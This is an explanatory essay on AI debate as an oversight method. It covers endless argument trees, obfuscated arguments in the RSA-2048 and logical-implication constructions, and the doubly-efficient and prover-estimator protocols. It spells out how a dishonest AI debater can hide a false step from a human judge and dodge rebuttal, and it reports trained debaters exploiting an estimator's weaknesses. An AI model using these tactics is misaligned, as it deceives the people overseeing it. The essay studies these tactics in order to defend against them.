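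A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report thought that arguments between people with opposed worldviews often have a similar problem. Worldviews are nearly consistent, so when someone points out a contradiction in one, the person who holds it can explain the contradiction away with another of their beliefs. Such arguments need not be endless in the mathematical sense, but comparing them step by step does not settle them.

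### Why a dishonest debater prefers its own tree

All the claims in Player 1's tree are true, so disputing them brings Player 2 closer to a leaf that the judge can verify. Player 2's own tree has no such leaf. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the nearest leaf of Player 1's tree is five rounds away, and the judge tosses a coin if the debate ends before reaching a leaf. If the debate follows Player 1's tree, Player 2 wins only if the debate ends early and it wins the toss, which happens about 20% of the time. If the debate follows Player 2's tree, it always ends in a coin toss, so Player 2 wins half the time.

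Player 2 also has a good reason for not saying which step is wrong. Demski said that Player 2 could tell the judge that failing to find the wrong assumption is not a concession, because the opponent may have a complex web of arguments that hides the contradiction deep in its branches or "pushes it off to infinity". This reply is often sound. For example, someone who reads a page of algebra ending in 1=2 is right to reject it before finding the mistake.

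The complaint also accurately describes Player 2's own argument. If Player 2's tree were less regular, Player 1 might have to make the same complaint about it, and a judge who cannot do the calculations would hear the same thing from both players. Honest debaters sometimes cannot locate an error, so a judge who treated "I cannot say which step is wrong" as an admission of defeat would sometimes rule against them.

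### What the marking rule says

Like the contradictory weather reports from Jones and Smith, the two opening arguments attack only each other's conclusions, so the marking rule leaves the question undecided.

Suppose Player 1 then attacks a premise of Player 2's argument by objecting that 2+3 is 5, because 2−1=1, 3+1=4 and 1+4=5. If Player 2 does not answer this objection, it is a leaf, so it stands and Player 2's argument falls. The argument for 4 has no other defeater, so it stands too.

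Player 2 then replies that 2+3 is 6 because 2+4 is 7. This reply contradicts the objection without disputing any of its steps, so the objection and the reply attack each other. Because every argument now has an attacker, Dung's grounded extension is empty and the question is undecided again. The result alternates as the debate continues.

| Latest argument | Status of the argument for 2+2=4 |
|---|---|
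| Player 2: 2+2=5, because 2+3=6 | Undecided |
| Player 1: no, 2+3=5 | Stands |
| Player 2: 2+3=6, because 2+4=7 | Undecided |
| Player 1: no, 2+4=6 | Stands |
| Player 2: 2+4=7, because 2+5=8 | Undecided |

Player 2 therefore can never establish 5 under the marking rule, but it can prevent a decision as long as it has the last word. The table assumes that the judge finds the two players' arguments about each sum equally good. A judge who could check all the support for 2+3=5 would consider Player 2's reply worse than the objection, so the reply would not count as a defeater under García and Simari's comparison. Player 2's tactic works only if Player 1's objections are also too large for the judge to check.

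García and Simari's requirement that a line be finite does not help a judge in a live debate, because the first ten exchanges of an endless line may look just like those of a long but finite one.

### Whether the published rules forced an answer

Shah replied that this was a reason to prefer the rules that Barnes and colleagues had published. As Shah described them, both sides make a claim, and each must then recurse on the other's argument. Shah had not realised that Demski was thinking of the 2018 game, which has no such requirement.

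Demski did not think the newer rules required specific rebuttals either, because objections are optional and the dishonest debater may choose which branch to follow. A dishonest debater who always chose one of the honest debater's objections could keep the debate in its own endless tree and away from the honest debater's finite one.

Shah replied that a player who disputes nothing is acknowledging that the opponent's argument would probably survive further debate, which does not guarantee a loss but "sure seems like a bad sign". He added that if the choice of branch systematically favoured dishonest players, the rules could require the debate to explore both players' arguments. Demski accepted that the gap might be easy to close, and said he had meant only that these particular rules left it open.

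### Making each side dispute the other's steps

The most direct repair is to enforce the requirement Shah had in mind. Player 2 would have to deny that 2−1=1, that 2+1=3 or that 1+3=4, or deny that these claims support the answer. The judge can check each of these denials, so Player 2 would lose in the next round. With a larger honest tree, Shah's proof would apply.

The requirement has to apply in every round. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could satisfy it by denying one subclaim and then defend that denial with a new independent argument. Somebody also has to decide whether a statement answers the point in dispute. A researcher replying to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposed that debaters in a tree-shaped debate should have to contest the current claim directly, rather than by implication, such as by attacking a claim higher in the tree. A debater asked about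 1+3, for example, could not reply that 2+2 is 5. For free-text debates, the researcher suggested that each side should set out its full case in its first speech, and that any later argument should respond directly to something new. Developers could prompt or train the judge to enforce this.

American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, has a related rule that speakers may not introduce new arguments in the last four speeches, which are rebuttals. But the same researcher, a former competitive debater, thought that pressure to win had worn away most of the rules in the most competitive American formats, leaving two sides, fixed speech times and an announced topic, which the debaters often do not discuss. This is one person's account, but it suggests that experienced competitors learn to avoid even the official topic if they can win some other way. Another researcher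 in the discussion warned that adding roles and rules makes self-play harder to analyse and might make it less effective.

The main problem with compulsory rebuttal is that it disadvantages honest debaters who know a conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano reduced this problem in one kind of case. Suppose an opponent claims both A and B, and a debater has good reason to think they are not both true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would not express this belief. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, a debater answers each of the opponent's questions assuming the opponent's earlier answers are correct. The debater can therefore give A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance, since B must be false if A is true.

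If Player 2 had to give a probability for every claim, a rule like this would also make it harder to reject the conclusion without disputing a particular claim. Player 1's three claims together imply that 2+2 is 4. If Player 2 gives that answer a 1% chance, its three conditional probabilities must multiply to 1% or less, so at least one of them must be below 22%, and the judge can see which claim to examine. With a hundred claims, Player 2 could give each one a probability above 95% and still reject the conclusion, so the rule reveals much less about a long argument. The December 2020 rules also allowed debaters to propose alternative answers but didn't require it.

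### Following both arguments

Shah proposes exploring both arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work as exploring one. In one line of debate, Player 2 has to challenge Player 1's claims until they reach a leaf, and in the other, Player 1 has to challenge Player 2's. So the dishonest player can no longer keep the debate away from the honest tree.

The estimate of twice the work assumes that, within each line, the objecting player must dispute the opponent's claims. If it can instead offer a new counter-argument at every level, and the rules require the debate to follow that too, the number of lines may double at each level, reaching 1,024 after ten levels. Parallel exploration therefore still needs compulsory rebuttal.

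It would take less work to follow one line of argument and pick a player at random each round to choose its direction, an option Barnes and Christiano mention. But suppose the honest player needs three choices in a row to reach a leaf, and the dishonest player uses each of its choices to move the debate to a new claim that is also three levels from a leaf. The debate will then take 14 rounds on average, or 2,046 if the nearest leaf is always ten levels away. The charge for choosing a branch in Barnes and Christiano's rules would penalize the dishonest player for these diversions, but it would also penalize the honest player for steering the debate back.

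When both lines end, the judge has one argument that reached a verified leaf and another that is unfinished. Barnes argues that an answer with a tree short enough for the debate beats any answer with only longer trees, so the first should win. Barnes was replying to Demski's worry about the analysis of the published rules. That analysis showed only that debaters would give *D-acceptable* answers, meaning that no other answer seems better to the judge after $D$ rounds of debate. Demski objected that dishonest debaters might meet this condition for every $D$ by using trees that never end.

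In the example, Player 1's tree is one level deep, so 4 should beat 5 under any reasonable limit. But if the honest answer to a harder question needs 12 levels and the debate allows only 10, the honest debater's argument will be unfinished at the end, just like the dishonest debater's endless one. The rule gives no way to tell them apart. Barnes's reply also depends on the honest debater finding the false claim in any dishonest tree that ends in time. Otherwise, both arguments may appear to finish successfully.

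### Committing to a whole argument

Barnes suggested that each debater commit to a whole tree and the other name its weakest or endless part. The limit on depth would then no longer matter, because Player 2 would have to commit to all its sums in advance and Player 1 would not have to follow them in order.

In the simplest version, suggested by a commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report, both debaters would begin by writing a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the other's text. If the honest debater quoted a sentence and called it unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences that support it. A dishonest Player 2 would have to stop writing somewhere, perhaps at 2+100=103. Player 1 could quote that line, and Player 2 would have no supporting sentence to quote in reply.

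The reply was that this suggestion works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But the time it takes grows with the length of the written argument. If debaters can write only texts of polynomial length, the method can handle problems in MA, but not all the problems in PSPACE that debate could handle under the 2018 analogy. MA is similar to NP, except that the checker may use random choices and has a small chance of error. Requiring a complete written case gives up the main attraction of tree-shaped debate, that the judge could trust an argument far too large for anyone to write out.

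With cross-examination, debaters don't have to write out the whole tree. Player 1 could ask a saved copy of Player 2 where its argument first reaches a sum that the judge can check. If the copy names a sum, Player 1 can show the judge that it is false. If the copy says no such sum exists, or names a different one each time, Player 1 can show the judge those answers. This is easy in the example because Player 2 uses the same rule at every level. In an irregular tree with many branches, Player 1 would first have to know which branch never ends.

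### Asking about length and penalising evasion

Player 1 could also ask how long Player 2's argument is. Demski thought this would put Player 2 at risk of contradicting itself in a debate with no time limit. If Player 2 says that the argument has 100 levels, 90 must remain after ten rounds and none after a hundred. Player 2 must then produce a claim that the judge can check, or admit that its first answer was false.

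The question is much less useful when the debate will end at an unknown time. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, a debate has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 rounds, so a debater who claims their argument is that long will almost never face the consequences. The judge could reject any argument that is longer than the debate is likely to last, but this would also reject some honest arguments, such as counting the primes below $2^{100}$ by repeated halving, which takes 100 levels.

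Demski noted that if Player 2 can choose which parts of an argument to address, it can probably avoid the question altogether. Demski therefore accepted Shah's proof for unlimited debates only if there was also a way to force answers, such as having the judge assume that a debater who repeatedly dodges a question is lying.

This penalty requires the judge to recognise evasion. When Player 2 says that it does not know which of Player 1's claims is wrong, it has answered the question, perhaps truthfully. A commenter on the report by Barnes and colleagues expected a debater without a good answer to argue instead that the point was irrelevant. The judge would then have to decide whether it was relevant, which could be as hard as the original question.

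The penalty could also hurt honest debaters. Another commenter pointed out that in team cross-examination, a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would probably answer it differently. If judges punished every unsatisfactory answer, dishonest debaters would have a reason to ask such questions. A penalty is easier to defend when the question is about a claim the debater has relied on, since an honest debater should usually know what that claim meant.

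### Treating silence as evidence

The remaining repair leaves debaters free to ignore the opponent's argument but has the judge hold this against them, as Shah suggested. Game theory research on ordinary debates gives this idea some support. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing about whether a band was good. A friend praises the musician on the far left, and the student has time for one reply. About 66% thought criticising the musician second from the left would be more persuasive than criticising the one fourth from the left. Glazer and Rubinstein's explanation is that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the speaker had no closer one.

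Their mathematical model shows that listeners can be right to do this. A listener must choose between two actions based on five facts, each equally likely to favour either action. The right choice is the one most of the facts favour. Two debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but each may reveal only one, which must favour that debater's side. The listener decides beforehand which replies will count as adequate answers to which arguments.

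Under one of the best rules, the only adequate answer to fact 1 is fact 2. If the first debater cites fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the listener can infer that fact 2 also favours the first debater. The listener then knows that two facts favour the first debater and one favours the second. There are four possible combinations for the other two facts, and the first debater has the majority in three of them. This rule gives the wrong result in only three of the 32 possible cases. A listener who accepted the same replies to every argument would get at least ten cases wrong, so noticing what a reply fails to address makes the listener much more accurate.

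The closest reply to the argument for 4 would be that one of its three claims is false, but Player 2 talks about 2+3 instead. A listener who reasons as Glazer and Rubinstein describe would correctly conclude that Player 2 had no closer reply. But the debaters in their model know every relevant fact and can state only true ones, so they omit a fact only when it favours the other side or when another fact makes a better reply. AI debaters may fail to mention an error because they cannot find it. They can also invent a close reply, so a judge who penalises distant replies may encourage false claims that particular steps are wrong.

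How much a judge can infer from a debater's silence about an opponent's argument depends on how often the debater finds errors. Suppose a debater alleges a faulty step in 30% of sound arguments and stays silent about the other 70%. If the debater finds the faulty step in 80% of unsound arguments and stays silent about the rest, silence raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to about 78%. If the debater finds it in only 10%, silence lowers the judge's confidence from 50% to about 44%. A judge who does not know which case applies cannot tell whether silence counts for or against the argument.

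When both debaters write their opening cases at the same time, as they do under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, neither case is a reply to the other, so the judge cannot fault Player 2's opening for ignoring Player 1's. The judge can learn something from a debater's silence only in the next stage, when each debater has read the other's case and can object to it.

The inference also assumes that debaters have learned to speak up when it would help them. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a related game in which one AI system argues for a claim and another estimates how likely its subclaims are to be true. The trained agents did not reliably learn the behaviour that the game's equilibrium was supposed to reward. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. A researcher replying to *Suggestions for improving debate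 protocols in AI safety* also mentioned that AI debaters tend to agree with each other too readily. If such a debater raises no objection, the judge learns little about whether the opponent's argument is sound.

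## When the honest debater cannot find the faulty step

A rule that requires debaters to object to a specific step puts an honest debater at a disadvantage if, like Player 2, they cannot say which claim is wrong. Barnes ran into this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other.

### The water pipes

Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water from both pipes would travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument for unequal jets would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. The dishonest side instead used Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, if the fluid stays at the same height and loses no energy. Applied to the pipes, the principle seemed to show that one had higher pressure and would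 therefore squirt water further.

The argument assumed that no energy was lost, yet its conclusion could be true only if energy was lost. So it had to contain a mistake, but the honest debater could not say where. According to Barnes and colleagues, the rules at the time had the judge assume that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

The honest side had a good reason for its view, and a judge might well find conservation of energy simpler and more convincing than Bernoulli's principle. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on this, because the judge would again be weighing one large argument against another. The energy argument is also an independent counter-argument, like Player 2's case for 2+2=5, and here the honest side has no other argument to offer.

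### Arguments too long to search

The team called the general difficulty the long computation problem. It arises because the 2018 theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find the error in any argument, however long. Real debaters sometimes can't find it, and if both are copies of one system, the debater who made the argument may not know where the error is either.

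Suppose the question is whether any string of 50 binary digits meets some condition. The honest debater has a general proof that one does, but doesn't know which. The dishonest debater claims that no string meeting the condition begins with 0 and that none begins with 1. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which to challenge, and must guess again at the next digit. If exactly one string meets the condition, the honest debater will find it in about one in a quadrillion debates.

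Counting can go wrong in the same way. In the prime-counting game, the honest debater knows the true count for each half. Suppose instead that the debaters can count exactly only over short intervals and have rough estimates for longer ones, but know the total for one very long interval. The dishonest debater adds 8 to that total and spreads the excess evenly over its estimates for the two halves. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show that either half is too high, so it picks one at random and leaves about half the excess behind. After three rounds, the excess is down to about 1. After ten, the debate has reached one of 1,024 short intervals, and only about eight have a wrong count, so the honest debater finds an error less than 1% of the time.

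### The factors of RSA-2048

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. They used the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument that is too large to search and whose faulty step neither debater can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes.

The honest debater claims that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, and supports this with a test that recognises composite numbers without factoring them. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing $2^{14}$ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 4, so 15 is composite, although the calculation does not reveal its factors, 3 and 5. The honest debater presents the test's result and a proof that the test is reliable.

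The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$.

For the trick to work, the claims should cover only possible factors up to the square root of RSA-2048. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so ruling out all of these factors would prove that RSA-2048 is prime. If the claims also covered larger numbers, the honest debater could always name a false one, because one of RSA-2048's two prime factors is below the square root and the other is above it.

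With this restriction, exactly one claim is false. If the honest debater could reliably identify it, it could factor the number by asking which half of the range contains the smaller prime, then which half of that half, and so on. About a thousand correct answers would be enough.

Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048. The largest comparable number to be factored is less than half as long in binary digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring it with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. At the end of November, Business Standard's *Explained* found that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break of RSA-2048, despite rumours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the research paper at the centre of the excitement did not concern RSA.

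The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, claiming that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano did not think this would fool a judge in practice. Finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so if nobody finds one, the proof is probably sound. Failing to find a flaw in the dishonest argument is very weak evidence that it is sound. A commenter asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest proof. The judge is more likely to be fooled when the two arguments are similar in length and style.

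### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic with this property. In logic, "if $P$ then $Q$", written $P \Rightarrow Q$, is false only when $P$ is true and $Q$ is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim $F$. It picks a proposition $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater can tell, and claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Together these imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, namely $A \Rightarrow F$ if $A$ is true and $A$ otherwise.

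To defend either claim, which we can call $P$, the debater picks a new undecided proposition $B$ and claims

$$B \Rightarrow P \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P.$$

These two claims imply $P$, so the judge will find nothing wrong with the inference. Both are true if $P$ is true, but if $P$ is false, whether each is true depends on $B$.

| $B$ | $B \Rightarrow P$ | $(B \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P$ |
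|---|---|---|
| True | False | True |
| False | True | False |

A true claim therefore always has two true subclaims, and a false claim has one true and one false. The number of claims doubles at each level, but only one claim per level is false, so after $k$ levels there is one false leaf among $2^k$. An honest debater who chooses branches at random for ten levels will reach it once in 1,024 tries on average.

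The dishonest debater does far less work, because the debate follows a single branch and it needs only one new proposition per round. Ten propositions are enough to hide the error among 1,024 leaves. The honest debater can do better than chance at finding the error only if it knows something about the chosen propositions, so the dishonest debater picks propositions that neither debater can decide.

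In ordinary language, the dishonest debater uses a looser version of the method. It looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that it can easily support a false conclusion.

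Barnes and Christiano built argument trees like this for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Near the top of each tree, they could not tell which half contained the mistake. They believed they could build such trees for every physics question they had studied.

The evidence for this is limited. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, which was not enough to convince other people. Shah, in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), was unsure whether the problem would arise in practice and thought general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it. Later researchers have mostly treated the problem as serious. *An alignment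 safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the main way a debate could fail to reach the result a full examination of the argument would give.

### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

An honest debater may give a long, correct argument while the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere in it. A dishonest debater may instead give an obfuscated argument while the honest opponent insists on the same thing. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and another who says a flaw is too likely.

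Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge, because every step in the first debate is correct and almost every step in the second is too. Suppose that each argument has 1,024 leaves, that the dishonest one has a single false leaf, and that the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely. The judge then checks leaves at random and finds them all correct.

| Leaves checked | Chance that the dishonest argument passes | Judge's confidence that the argument is honest |
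|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50.02% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |
| 512 | 50% | 67% |
| 922 | 10% | 91% |

To be about 90% confident, the judge must check about 90% of the leaves, so the debate saves almost no work.

The judge could instead look for signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can show two of the possible signs as well. The first is that the argument does not match the debater's real reason for believing the answer. An honest debater may have reached its answer through intuitions that it cannot justify to the judge, and must then build a different argument. The second is that the argument is long and fails if any one of its many steps is false. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest trees for comparison, and each had about 30 nodes before they had expanded half of it. At the leaves, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points,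 roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The honest debater can still win if it can persuade the judge that an opponent would have found any real flaw, as with the short proof about RSA-2048. This fails if an opponent could have missed one, if the honest debater doesn't know whether an opponent could have, or if it knows only from experience with many similar problems and cannot pass that experience on.

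No simple rule for handling unexplained doubt works for both obfuscated and honest arguments. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent cannot name a faulty step, an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves nearly always wins. If the judge lets general doubt defeat an argument, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument just by doubting it. Later protocols try to avoid this choice by having the doubter assign probabilities to the steps.

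### What limited debaters can support

The 2018 analogy suggested that debate could reach PSPACE, and the argument about cross-examination raised this to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters can run only polynomial-time procedures, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which have a complete written argument short enough for the debaters to have checked themselves.

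This follows from how much work a random search takes. If the debaters have enough computing power to search a large tree for one false leaf, they may as well write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human look for errors in both. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves the related result that a single prover can provide the same guarantees as a debate in which the honest opponent is efficient. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also proves a lower bound on the work needed to find a flawed subclaim, for any protocol in which human judgements can be obtained only by asking for them.

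*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows how a recursive debate can become as long as a complete explanation. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 100 steps, but a human can follow each step only if the system expands it into 100 smaller ones. A complete explanation would take 10,000 steps. In a recursive debate, one debater writes out the 100 large steps, the other points to the faulty one, and the first expands only that one, so the debate takes 200 steps. But if neither debater knows which large step is wrong, they have to expand all of them, which takes 10,000 steps again.

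The problem does not arise when an argument is short enough to search completely, or when it can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. For instance, if a conclusion could be false only when at least a fifth of the steps were false, 20 random checks would find a false step about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on neither kind of argument.

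They gave a practical reason for this. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning much shorter, and the expert may trust them because of long experience. An AI system may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In the interview with Filan, Barnes considered whether it could defend such a rule in a debate by stating how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to challenge one figure. But an efficient system will not have kept those records, so neither debater would know which half to challenge.

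Barnes thought iterated amplification had an equivalent problem. The system might split a question into subquestions it can't answer, and nobody could tell this apart from a good split without unpacking the whole tree.

### Other ways to object

A commenter on the December 2020 report proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but noted that the honest debater's reason might be a feeling, gained from working through many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another clean. Debate is poor at checking this sort of knowledge, which comes from patterns in many examples rather than explicit reasoning. Barnes could find a mechanics argument "a bit fishy" because energy arguments are usually simpler, but would have had no idea which arguments were reasonable in quantum physics. Most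 judges would be in that position with any advanced subject.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a way to test such a suspicion. The honest debater sets the dishonest one problems that are related to the subproblems in its argument, but to which the honest debater secretly knows the answers. With RSA-2048, for example, the honest debater could multiply two large primes it has chosen and ask which half of the range contains the smaller one. If the dishonest debater does no better than chance, the judge learns that its argument rests on questions it can't answer. The method requires problems that are similar enough to the subproblems and easy to build with a known answer, and it works only in some cases.

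Requiring fully written arguments that each side can quote would also prevent obfuscation. The dishonest debater could not write out the case that RSA-2048 is prime, because it would have to rule out far too many possible factors. But the requirement is a heavy burden on honest debaters. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an AI system that has written a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

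Cross-examination, as the 2019 rules define it, does not help much either. In the logical construction, the honest debater could ask a saved copy of its opponent whether $B$ is true, but the copy can truthfully answer that it doesn't know without contradicting anything. Even if the copy commits to every claim in the tree, the honest debater still has to find the false one, which the argument for NEXP assumed it could do.

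Later, in a discussion with a critic of debate, Shah suggested a broader use of cross-examination. The critic imagined an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The inventor plugs in a device, it runs, and the judge is impressed. The opponent says that perpetual motion is impossible, but the judge has never heard of the idea.

Shah first answered by splitting the objection into parts: energy is conserved, electricity is energy, the box has no endless source of it, and these facts together rule out endless electricity. The inventor would have to dispute one of these parts, and the debate would continue on that point alone until it reached something concrete, such as the result of an experiment, so the judge would not need to understand the rest. But Shah expected obfuscated arguments to be a problem for this approach, because both debaters may know from theory that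 the box cannot work but not know what is wrong with the inventor's explanation.

The opponent could then question a copy of the inventor that has no memory of the debate. If this copy agrees that perpetual motion machines are impossible, the inventor has contradicted itself, and the judge can rule against it without finding the faulty step. The critic objected that both debaters are the same AI system, so the same is true of both. Shah replied that only a dishonest debater has to change its answer between contexts. Penalising inconsistency should therefore favour honesty in training.

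This use of cross-examination requires a copy that doesn't know which side it should defend. Under the 2019 rules, the copy has just written a statement for the dishonest side, so it can go on defending the false conclusion without contradicting anything. The judge must also be able to see that the copy's answer conflicts with the inventor's claim. The critic asked what would happen if nobody could explain "energy" to the judge. Shah did not expect the gap between judge and debaters to be that wide, given unlimited time for explanation, and wanted developers to keep it small. The critic thought gaps this wide were already common between people.

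The method also fails if the inventor sincerely believes in the box, because every copy will then give the same wrong answer. Shah considered this outside the purpose of debate, which is to get the best answer that the AI system's knowledge allows.

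## Replacing rebuttal with probability estimates, 2023 to 2025

Two later protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by changing what the debaters must do. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), one debater writes out its whole computation, so an honest opponent can find any error by redoing the work. In prover-estimator debate (2025), the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the error.

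### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, starts with the example of an AI system that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But paying experts to read every draft in full would make training far too expensive. The three researchers wanted to get the same assurance as a full expert reading by showing a person only a few sentences.

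The name refers to efficiency for both the honest debater and the human judge. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation. Unlike in the 2018 theory, the honest debater can win with limited computing power, even if its opponent has no limit.

Suppose debater A has to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, following a plan written in ordinary language. At each step, A records what it did and why, including the text it relied on to keep or drop a study. Debater B reads along and may stop the review at any step it thinks is wrong. The judge then checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

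Because people's judgements vary, A gives probabilities. For example, A might drop a study for a methodological flaw and estimate a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw. If B stops the debate at that step, human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins. If B lets the step pass, a random draw with a 75% chance of "flawed" decides whether the study counts as flawed, and the review continues. Each debater contributes a random number to the draw without seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.

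B can only object to a specific step. It cannot offer a rival review, as Player 2 did when it argued separately that 2+2=5. Obfuscation also fails, because A has left nothing to explain later. However well A has hidden a mistake, B can find it by repeating the computation and comparing the results, which takes about as much work as A did.

The protocol covers problems whose answers come with a complete argument that people could check in full, even if that would take them a very long time. A may invent the plan itself, provided it also writes a step-by-step justification. The protocol cannot handle answers that lack a complete argument of manageable length, although recursive debate was supposed to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether another protocol could handle some of these.

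A could also misreport each probability so slightly that no single report is worth stopping, but a million such reports could reverse the answer. The theorem therefore assumes that there is a number $K$ such that shifting every judgement's probability by at most $\delta$ shifts the final answer's probability by less than $K\delta$. The judge's work grows with $K^2$, so in a computation of a million steps the protocol saves work only if $K$ is well below 1,000.

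Even with $K=1$, the constants in the proof require about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step. If people's judgements never varied, one would be enough. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and is not a practical estimate of how many are needed. It also guarantees the honest side a win in only 60% of debates, but an honest debater with that success rate wins the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

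The paper gives a reason for having a second debater. Classic theorems let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful system, but they fail when the computation depends on human judgements that nobody can write down as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-system methods to such computations, so the opponent may be unnecessary for part of what doubly-efficient debate covers.

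### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* brings back recursion, so that nobody has to write out the full argument. A prover answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims, and an estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to examine, a choice the opponent made in earlier recursive protocols, and must say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.

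Code review works similarly. A reviewer often can't point to a bug but can tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The programmer then has to produce enough tests to make the doubt unreasonable.

A debate goes as follows.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
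3. The estimator gives a probability for the first subclaim, and a random draw with that probability marks it true or false. The estimator does the same for each later subclaim, and may take the earlier draws into account.
4. The prover gains or loses points according to whether these draws bear out what it said about the estimator's earlier probability.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it.
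6. At the bottom, the judge decides the remaining claim directly.

The scoring checks the estimator's figures against one another. Let $p$ be the probability that the estimator first gave a claim, and let $p'$ be the probability that its new figures for the subclaims imply. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the prover called $p$ too low, $-1$ if it called $p$ too high and 0 if it called $p$ about right. On average, the prover scores

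$$w\,s\,(p' - p)$$

where $w$ is the weight of the round. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces $p'$, as 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover also receives an opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weights increase from round to round, so that late evidence counts for more than early evidence.

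### One round with numbers

Suppose an honest prover says that there are eight primes up to 20, and the judge can count primes only in ranges of ten numbers. The prover splits the claim into two subclaims, that there are four primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Both must be true for the answer to stand. The weights are 1/4 for the opening reward, 1/2 for the check on the subclaims and 1 for the judge's verdict.

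An estimator that gives every claim a 100% chance loses only the opening reward of 0.25. If it instead gives the main claim a 40% chance, the opening reward averages only 0.10, but the prover challenges this estimate as too low, and the estimator has to assign probabilities to the subclaims. The table shows three ways it could do so.

| Estimator's approach | Primes up to 10 | Primes from 11 to 20 | Chance that both are right | Prover's gain from the subclaims | Prover's gain from the judge | Prover's total |
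|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Put all the doubt on one count | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Split the doubt | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

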